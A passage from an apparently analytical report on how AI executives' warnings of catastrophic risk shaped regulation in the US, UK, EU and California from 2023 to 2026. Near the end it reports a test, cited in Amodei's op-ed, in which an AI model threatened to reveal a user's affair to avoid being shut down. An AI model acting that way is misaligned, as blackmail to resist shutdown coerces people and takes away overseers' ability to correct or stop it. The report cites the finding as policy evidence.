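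Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, preferred to educate his colleagues first. He held nine closed-door forums between September and December 2023. At the first, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg met with union leaders and critics of the industry. Schumer told reporters afterwards that he had asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and that everyone in the room had raised a hand. Senators learned almost nothing from that answer about which rules the companies would accept.

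Schumer's bipartisan group published its roadmap in 2024, recommending at least $32 billion in spending over three years on AI development and safeguards. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that there was "little follow up". It also notes that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies at all, and that a bipartisan bill on children's safety online stalled repeatedly. Given that record, Congress would probably have failed to pass AI legislation whatever Altman had told it. This weakens the reassurance reading, whose supporters might blame the comfortable atmosphere of the forums for the inaction.

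### Sunak meets the company heads

British policy changed more visibly after the warnings. In March 2023 Sunak's government had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and judged it too early to act on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government had also set aside £100 million for a taskforce originally meant to build national capability and encourage people to use the technology.

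On 24 May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met Sunak at Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued that day, lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats", and mentions voluntary actions the companies were considering. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the dangers of AI. In this account, he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release.

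The dates in this account conflict, because the Center for AI Safety did not publish the risk statement until six days later. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the sources may have merged two memories. Accounts also differ over who proposed an international summit. In TIME's version, Sunak invited the three executives to a summit Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues write that the company heads argued Britain could lead one, and trace the idea to a House of Lords committee in 2018. If the executives did propose it, they helped both to prompt the government's response and to choose its form, which was much gentler than a statute.

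Within weeks the government had turned the taskforce towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the March pause letter. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) of 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers, including the most extreme ones, so leading on AI meant leading on safety. He announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. The pause letter and critics in both houses of Parliament had been pushing in the same direction since the spring, but Sunak gave the developers' warnings as his reason, and the timing is consistent with that.

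Downing Street did not yet know what the access would consist of. Officials asked for the model weights, which would have allowed a deeper inspection than a chat window. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would have wanted them too. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would keep classified information out of the models. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

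### The October speech and Bletchley

Senior British ministers had meanwhile begun repeating the risk statement. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, repeated its words to the United Nations General Assembly in September. Sunak quoted it on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society, the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that the risk was not something to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. But because so many of the largest developers were giving the warning, he said, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". His reasoning was close to the argument that the warnings are credible because they go against the companies' own interests.

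Sunak then objected that only the developers were testing their models for safety. He said that they did not always understand what the models might become able to do, that competition gave them reasons to hurry, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, partly because he believed in innovation and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute, which would grow out of the taskforce and test new models.

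Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the second reason. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it too bleak to suggest that nobody understands AI, given how much researchers had already done to explain it and map its risks. But the warnings had made Sunak's reason easier to give, because executives who stress that their systems are mysterious provide an argument for studying them before legislating.

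The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm, according to *Affirmative safety* (2024). In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced that Bengio would chair a scientific report on the state of AI, that Britain and the United States would each set up a safety institute, and that "like-minded governments" and companies would work together to test models before release. Perrigo (2023) wrote in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* that the testing agreement was light on detail. At the follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised, again voluntarily, to write safety frameworks for their frontier models.

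Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, used the warnings against Sunak, whom he called an "inaction man". He said it was not good enough to tell the public about risks that could end their way of life and then rule out rushing to regulate, and he called for binding requirements. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful models. Labour won and Kyle became technology secretary, but no bill appeared. Ritchie and his co-authors suggest that ministers feared losing investment, particularly from American firms that could go elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 Kyle was describing changes to the institute as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

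Sunak's later comments are the clearest support from this period for the view that the warnings reassured lawmakers. In November 2025 he told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were working really well with the security researchers in London. He was citing voluntary cooperation as a reason not to legislate. His comments are weaker evidence about 2023 because he had opposed early legislation before he met the executives, so they cannot have talked him out of it, and because he had become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic by the time he spoke to Olson.

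### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before Altman testified, so the warnings can't explain why Europe has one. The original draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did little to address the risk of mass death.

Von der Leyen quoted the risk statement in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She then urged Europe to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and called for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. She used the statement to support a binding law, whereas Sunak used it to introduce a testing body and a refusal to rush regulation. But her own Commission had proposed the act, and she would have wanted it passed even if the Center for AI Safety had never published the statement.

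The warnings are more likely to have affected what the act contains. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for providers of general-purpose systems, who would have to give information to the businesses building on those systems. A later addition covered general-purpose models with "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ritchie and colleagues connect this category to the prospect that a few very large systems would dominate the market and that their capabilities would bring new dangers. It was the kind of rule the executives favoured, with a high threshold that only a handful of companies would exceed. But ChatGPT's success is enough to explain most of these additions, since lawmakers could hardly pass an AI law that ignored the world's most famous AI product. The European threshold was also a tenth of Biden's, so it would cover models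 about 20 months sooner if the computation used in training runs grows fourfold each year.

On 24 May 2023, the day he met Sunak and the week after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said that the company had no plans to leave. His objection to the draft was compatible with his request to the Senate, since someone can want strict rules for dangerous future systems and still oppose a law whose definitions might treat ChatGPT as high-risk.

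In June 2023, TIME published documents it had obtained from the Commission about OpenAI's lobbying. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, the company had argued that GPT-3 was not inherently a high-risk system. The version of the act that Parliament approved in June did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result. The paper was written before ChatGPT's release and eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, so it can't prove, as some readers believed, that he had told senators one thing and Brussels another. It does show that OpenAI tried to narrow a binding rule that was under consideration, and lawmakers in 2023 had no example of the company trying to widen one.

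### Learning about a model and stopping it

Most of what governments gained in 2023 was information, or somebody to collect it.

| Measure | Legal form | What it asked of developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Voluntary | Test future models and publish reports | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | Binding until January 2025 | Report training plans, security and test results | None in the reporting rules |
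| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Never enacted | Obtain a licence and submit to audits | Refusal of a licence |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Public body with no legal power over developers | Allow early testing, by agreement | None |
| EU AI Act | Statute, adopted in 2024 | Meet extra duties above a computing threshold | Yes, once in force |

The European exception came from a process the executives did not start. Under the act as adopted, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. No official gained a similar power in 2023 in Washington or London, where politicians were responding more directly to the company leaders.

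It was reasonable to begin by gathering information, because officials who can't test a model have no good way of deciding when to block it. Amodei made this point about measurement in July. The British institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before release, and was working on capability thresholds that could trigger stricter rules. TIME quotes two of the institute's leaders as writing that such tests give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when, and how to intervene".

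But the institute could not intervene itself, and it needed the companies' goodwill to see the next model. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said that it wanted to preserve its relationships with them and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". He also said that his team could find dangers but could not certify a model as safe. Sunak's later confidence was based on tests that, according to Irving, were not strong enough to rule out all the risks.

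By letting outsiders look for faults in unreleased products, the companies risked an embarrassing discovery, which is more than Altman risked by asking for a licence or signing a one-sentence statement. In CSET's terms, early access was an instalment cost, and a company could stop bearing it. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that campaigners thought Google DeepMind was failing to honour its commitments by releasing models in a novel way, and that no rules required developers to hand over models for evaluation.

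## California's SB 1047 in 2024

California's SB 1047 left the companies less room to stay vague than Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan had. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It would have placed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

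Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it and helped shape it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had published the risk statement; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action.

### What the bill required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold Wiener took from Biden's executive order. Later drafts covered only models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models on the market had used roughly a tenth of the threshold number of operations, so none were covered. If that number kept growing fourfold a year, the first covered models would appear in early 2026.

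The duties concerned "critical harms". The final text of California State Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also lists mass casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. These harms cover both misuse and loss of control, the two dangers that the executives had described.

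| | Version of March 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million |
| Before training | The developer decides whether it can rule out dangerous abilities. If it can't, it writes a safety protocol and makes sure it can shut the model down | Every developer writes a protocol, publishes a redacted copy and makes sure it can shut the model down |
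| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |
| Audits | Where appropriate | By an independent auditor, every year from 2026 |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a new Board of Frontier Models to approve its regulations |

The safety protocol was a written plan for how the developer would test a model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and switching off every copy that the developer controlled. Open-source programmers had feared that they would have to build a remote off switch into models that anyone could download, but amendments in June clarified that the bill did not require this.

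California law already makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take ordinary care. SB 1047 would have added specific duties and let the state attorney general enforce them. The spring version allowed the attorney general to seek a penalty of up to 10% of a model's training cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The August amendments narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

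The same amendments changed the legal standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk to "reasonable care", a familiar idea in negligence law that concerns a company's conduct more than the outcome. Lying to the state would be a civil matter instead of a crime. The bill became stricter in one respect, because compulsory audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, the date in the June draft.

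### The industry's words in the supporters' case

Senator Scott Wiener relied on the warnings from the start. His office's press release announcing the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, said that scientists, engineers and "business leaders" had repeatedly warned policymakers of severe consequences.

The analyses that committee staff write before each bill's hearing show how the warnings entered the debate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April, quotes the risk statement and names Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever among its signatories. The analysis also quotes Altman's written testimony to Congress that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release.

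The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, had complained that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The staff replied that this complaint contrasted directly with what industry leaders and leading academics had publicly declared. The executives' warnings had made it harder for a lobbyist to dismiss a safety bill, which is consistent with the view that such warnings spurred regulation.

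In June the bill reached the Assembly, the lower house. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) begins with an open letter from current and former employees of frontier developers. They wrote that the risks included human extinction and that "AI companies themselves have acknowledged these risks". They also wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate governance arrangements would not be enough to change this. The employees thus treated the companies' warnings as evidence of the danger, but not as a reason to trust the companies. The committee's staff agreed, and called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight against the loss of control that the employees described.

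Supporters also cited the companies' promises. The Senate staff noted that the "very companies" the bill would regulate had committed to similar safeguards at the White House, and the Assembly staff wrote that developers already claimed to carry out the required risk assessments. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Ee and O'Brien had wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would help or block regulation, and Wiener treated them as a starting point for legislation.

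### Where the companies stood

| Company | Earlier warning | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the risk statement and asked Congress for a licensing agency | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the risk statement and told the Senate that AI could soon help people make biological weapons | "Support if amended" in July; in August, benefits probably exceed costs |
| Google | Hassabis, head of its DeepMind laboratory, signed the risk statement | Opposed |
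| Meta | None from its chief executive | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Its chief technology officer signed the risk statement | Neutral, but preferred a national law |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, signed the pause letter | Musk supported it |

*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) contrasts the executives' talk of extinction with these positions and concludes that they wanted regulation until someone tried to regulate them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill, so even companies that said little in public had a group lobbying against it on their behalf. The charge of hypocrisy fits some of the companies better than others. Meta's leaders had never claimed that AI might kill everyone, so their opposition did not contradict their earlier statements.

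OpenAI took no public position until mid-August. On 21 August its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. Its reasons were that biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, that the agencies with the relevant expertise are federal, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California.

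The national security argument deserves weight because a state attorney general has no intelligence service or weapons laboratory. It is also consistent with Altman's 2023 request to Congress. But *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that by the summer of 2024 Congress had mostly given up on AI legislation until after the election. Kwon's letter named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which he said would back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and teach people about AI. None of these measures would require OpenAI to do anything, and the letter did not repeat Altman's call for a licensing agency.

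OpenAI also cited the voluntary commitments, along with Biden's executive order, as signs that Washington was already making progress, which was the opposite of how Wiener used them.

Wiener replied the same day. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, he said that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the board but objected to a state being in charge of them, not to what they would require. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that Wiener called the prospect of companies leaving California a "tired argument" because the bill would still cover them if they did business there.

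### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic criticised the bill in far more detail. In its first letter, dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) cited Amodei's Senate testimony and said that catastrophic misuse and destructive autonomous behaviour would probably become possible in the near future. It did not believe that private companies had adequate incentives to manage these risks, which came close to directly rejecting the idea that industry experts had them under control. Yet the company declined to support the bill as it stood.

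Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before harm had occurred. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, and it found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. If a company had such trouble with its own policy, Anthropic argued, a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might well require the wrong things. It proposed requiring companies to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, without letting the state dictate the contents. If a catastrophe then occurred and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic said that a laptop's maker can't stop a terrorist from using it, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse.

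This plan would let companies learn, and Anthropic thought it should appeal even to people who doubted the danger. Its weakness is that liability deters the largest harms least, because no company can pay out more than it owns and a lawsuit is of little use after the kind of disaster the risk statement mentions. The plan was also looser than Amodei's recommendation to the Senate a year earlier that powerful new models should have to pass safety tests before release. In June 2024 he said on a podcast that SB 1047 regulated too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. But he had told the senators he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and the final bill's audits would have started in January 2026.

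Wiener's team liked most of Anthropic's proposals and adopted several. The August amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, limited enforcement before harm occurred, removed the threat of perjury charges and required developers to publish their protocols. They also included Anthropic's $10 million threshold, so a company that spent less than that adapting another developer's model would not become responsible for it. The team kept the checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power and the protections for contractors who report violations, both of which Anthropic had wanted to remove.

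On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic (2024) still objected that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, that the deadline for reporting incidents was too short and that the whistleblower protections were too broad. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) also reports a concern about binding state requirements for auditors. But Amodei also argued in the letter that tying safety protocols to liability would push companies to deal with foreseeable risks early.

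In July Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature accepted all of its amendments, so the company also made a concession. It did so while the outcome was still open, which counts in its favour. But it stopped short of endorsing the bill, and it conceded only after Wiener had removed some of the parts it found most burdensome.

Musk's support was plainer. On 26 August he posted that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass the bill. xAI could expect the bill to cover it because of the size of the models it was training. It would have had the same duties as the leading companies and less experience of meeting them, which weakens the cynical view that a newcomer has little to lose from a rule that also binds the leaders.

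Other opponents worried that the bill would hurt smaller developers. Ng did not count SB 1047 among the "sensible proposals", and LeCun predicted that Meta would be fine but that AI start-ups would die. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, campaigned hard against the bill. Supporters answered that a start-up able to spend $100 million on one training run could afford to test the result. The opponents' better argument was that people might modify an open model after release in ways its developer couldn't control. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for open models, pointed out that public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train large models.

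OpenAI and Google's opposition to the bill bears on the accusation that the companies had warned of catastrophe to burden their rivals. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. If OpenAI and Google had agreed and wanted this, they would have had reason to support the bill. Their opposition suggests that they expected it to harm them more than it would protect them.

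### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The prospect of it becoming law then set off intense lobbying by the technology industry, according to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, and the Senate approved it a day later. An encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, records the final tallies as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Each differs by one vote from the tally Wiener's office announced at the time. Votes against the bill in the Senate had grown from one to nine, although the amendments had made it milder in most respects.

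Newsom returned it unsigned a month later. In his veto message Newsom (2024) gave several reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones could prove just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model.
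- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.
- It might hold back innovation in a state that was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The first two reasons conflict, because one faults the bill for covering too little and the other for covering too much. Wiener made this point in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He repeated that the companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were "real and rapidly increasing", and said that their voluntary commitments were unenforceable. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, noted that the bill mostly required a developer to have, disclose and follow a safety policy, which is hard to reconcile with Newsom's talk of stringent standards.

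### The danger or the remedy

Newsom's message reads mainly as doubt about the bill's approach. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

Some of Newsom's wording suggests doubt about how close the danger was. He praised bills aimed at "specific, known risks" and wrote of protecting the public from "actual threats", phrases that fit deepfakes better than a weapon nobody has yet built with AI. He also asked for evidence about where capabilities were heading, which left open the possibility that catastrophe was not near. His agreement with Wiener about the danger is weak evidence of what he believed, because a governor can affirm a danger without consequence while vetoing the bill that addresses it.

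Newsom's veto message offers little evidence that the companies' warnings had reassured him. He did not suggest that OpenAI or Anthropic could manage the risk by themselves, and he did not mention their commitments. The experts he relied on worked for government or universities. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute and to risk analyses by state agencies, and he convened a new advisory group that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. That group's work led to SB 53, Wiener's 2025 successor bill.

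### Did the warnings pass the bill, and did the companies kill it?

There is good evidence that the warnings helped the bill through the legislature. Wiener, who wrote the bill, cited them, and two committees' staff quoted them and used them to rebut a lobbyist. But a quotation in a staff analysis does not show that any member changed a vote. Press releases from Wiener's office also gave far more space to endorsements from Hinton and Bengio than to anything a chief executive had said. The legislature's interest in AI risk also predates the Senate hearings. In 2018 it endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of 2017 conference guidelines that describe the risks of AI as potentially catastrophic or existential. Hassabis had also endorsed the principles, so he played a small part in that earlier history.

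The warnings probably helped the bill most by shaping the debate. Many opponents accepted its purpose but objected to how it was drafted. After the veto, even the California Chamber of Commerce, which had led a coalition against the bill, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical", though it said SB 1047 had "missed the mark" (CalChamber 2024).

It is harder to argue that the companies' opposition defeated the bill. Those who had warned of catastrophe were split, with OpenAI and Google against, Musk in favour and Anthropic mildly positive by the end. OpenAI announced its opposition only two weeks before the Assembly voted, and the bill still passed comfortably. Newsom then rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. His complaint about the size of models is closer to one the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had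 been making since April.

Newsom was also under pressure from his own party. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter of 7 August that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". In a further letter, released on 19 August, members acknowledged the amendments but still found substantial problems (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). OpenAI quoted Lofgren's letter approvingly in its own, even though she doubted the danger that Altman had warned of.

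Calvert's point about advice that goes against an adviser's leanings suggests that OpenAI's opposition could have mattered more than its late arrival implies. Altman had a reputation for wanting regulation after his Senate testimony, so Newsom might have learned more about the bill's quality from OpenAI's opposition than from another venture capitalist's. In that case, the earlier warnings would have made the later opposition more persuasive. The veto message doesn't confirm this, since Newsom named no company. But if OpenAI and Google had joined Anthropic in backing the August version, he would have found it harder to say that the bill threatened innovation, because the firms with the most to lose would have been asking him to sign it.

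## Federal preemption and election spending, January 2025 to August 2026

Newsom's veto left California without a safety law for frontier models, and within four months Donald Trump had rescinded Biden's reporting rules. Trump's advisers saw regulation mainly as a handicap in a race with China. Altman and Amodei had both signed the risk statement, but Altman's company, OpenAI, asked for protection from state laws, while Amodei fought a plan to suspend them. By 2026 OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposing sides in congressional elections.

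### OpenAI's request for preemption

In March 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for an AI action plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary exchange in a letter from Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Participating companies would keep the government informed about their models' risks and abilities through a single "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department. In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

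Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He argued that such laws helped China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, which had just released a strong and freely available model. This enforcement problem is real, but a federal safety law would have it too, so it doesn't explain why states in particular shouldn't regulate AI.

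The letter did mention biological, nuclear and cyber threats as dangers the government should help companies manage. In 2023, the companies intended their White House commitments to last until Congress passed a law. Lehane was now offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from law, which is how the reassurance reading predicts companies will use such promises. Google also wanted federal preemption, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

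### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, his first testimony to Congress in two years. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by praising the light regulation of the early internet. He complained that many in the AI industry had "foolishly" supported testing regimes and official guidance. He also said that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of California's legislature had passed it comfortably.

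Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the official transcript of the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The licensing agency he had requested in 2023 would also have required prior approval.

The two positions can be partly reconciled. Cruz had described an especially burdensome system, and Altman's licence was meant for the approach to AGI, not the products of 2023. But Altman told Cruz's committee in writing that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. On that timeline, Congress had less than four years to set up licensing, which weakened the reason for waiting.

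Altman was also the least enthusiastic of the four witnesses about technical standards. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He told Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules, and that slowing down was in nobody's interest.

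Altman still thought some policy was good. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said "No." But he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." He gave no fuller explanation of the change, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called "a notable shift in posture".

The senators' positions had shifted too. Schatz said he didn't think anybody, even on the Democratic side, was proposing European-style preapproval. Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licences for models like GPT-4 less than two years earlier, though neither sat on this committee. Opponents of licensing could now quote Altman's 2025 remarks, though senators who still wanted it could quote what he said in 2023.

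Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, told the witnesses that despite worries about "Terminator and Skynet", he slept better "knowing that you guys are behind the wheel", and that they needed the government to stay out of their way. The remark is weak evidence that warnings reassure lawmakers, because Sheehy was half joking and the witnesses had not just warned him of anything. Altman's opening remarks were about his childhood computer and the promise of American innovation. His written statement did say that AGI would create new risks, but it then moved on to OpenAI's testing and predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". Sheehy's comfort came from trust in capable people who sounded optimistic, and an alarming message might not have had the same effect.

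Late in the hearing John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Altman about the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Altman said that humanity should approach such a change with "humility and some caution" but found it tremendously exciting. A lawmaker who remembered his earlier warnings might have concluded from this milder answer that the danger had receded, although Altman expected the systems he had once wanted licensed to arrive within four years.

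### The ten-year moratorium

Cruz ended by asking the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". He did not endorse a ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee was attempting such a ban, in text that the blogger thezvi described in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* as "outright preemption, without replacement".

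The committee put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending, the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and that she opposed it.

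In June Amodei attacked the moratorium in the New York Times. In his opening, which OODA Loop's *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don’t Let A.I. Companies off the Hook* reproduces, he asked readers to imagine a bot that learns they plan to shut it down and threatens to tell their spouse about an affair. He then explained that Anthropic's newest model had done this in a test. He used this embarrassing finding about his own product to argue that states should keep their power over companies like his.

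Amodei mainly argued that a ten-year moratorium would bind the states through a period that nobody could foresee. He expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years and wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off", in a passage that Fortune (2025) quoted. A reader could accept this argument without believing that AI might cause extinction. Amodei wanted a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they tested their models, and he accepted that it could replace state laws. Without such a law, he wrote, the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

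This position put Anthropic at odds with much of its industry and with the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

Cruz's Senate version put federal broadband money at risk for states that regulated AI. Inside Privacy reported that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan. Marsha Blackburn, who had asked Russell in 2023 whether the industry could regulate itself, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have halved the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for removal on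 1 July. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly lost.

The senators who led the opposition to the AI moratorium mostly gave reasons other than catastrophic risk. Blackburn was concerned about children's online safety and consumer privacy. Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup (2025) reported that the dissenting Republicans cited deepfakes, threats to jobs and states' rights.

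One direct sign that an executive's warning was useful to the moratorium's opponents is a Senate Commerce Committee web page critical of the Republican plan, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, which quotes Amodei's article among its ten objections. He is the only head of an AI company on the list. The quoted passage is about speed, not the blackmail test or mass death. Encode AI, the youth movement that had sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, is also on the list, objecting to the moratorium because of deepfake pornography and scams. Even campaigners who had worked on catastrophic risk apparently thought that present harms would persuade more senators.

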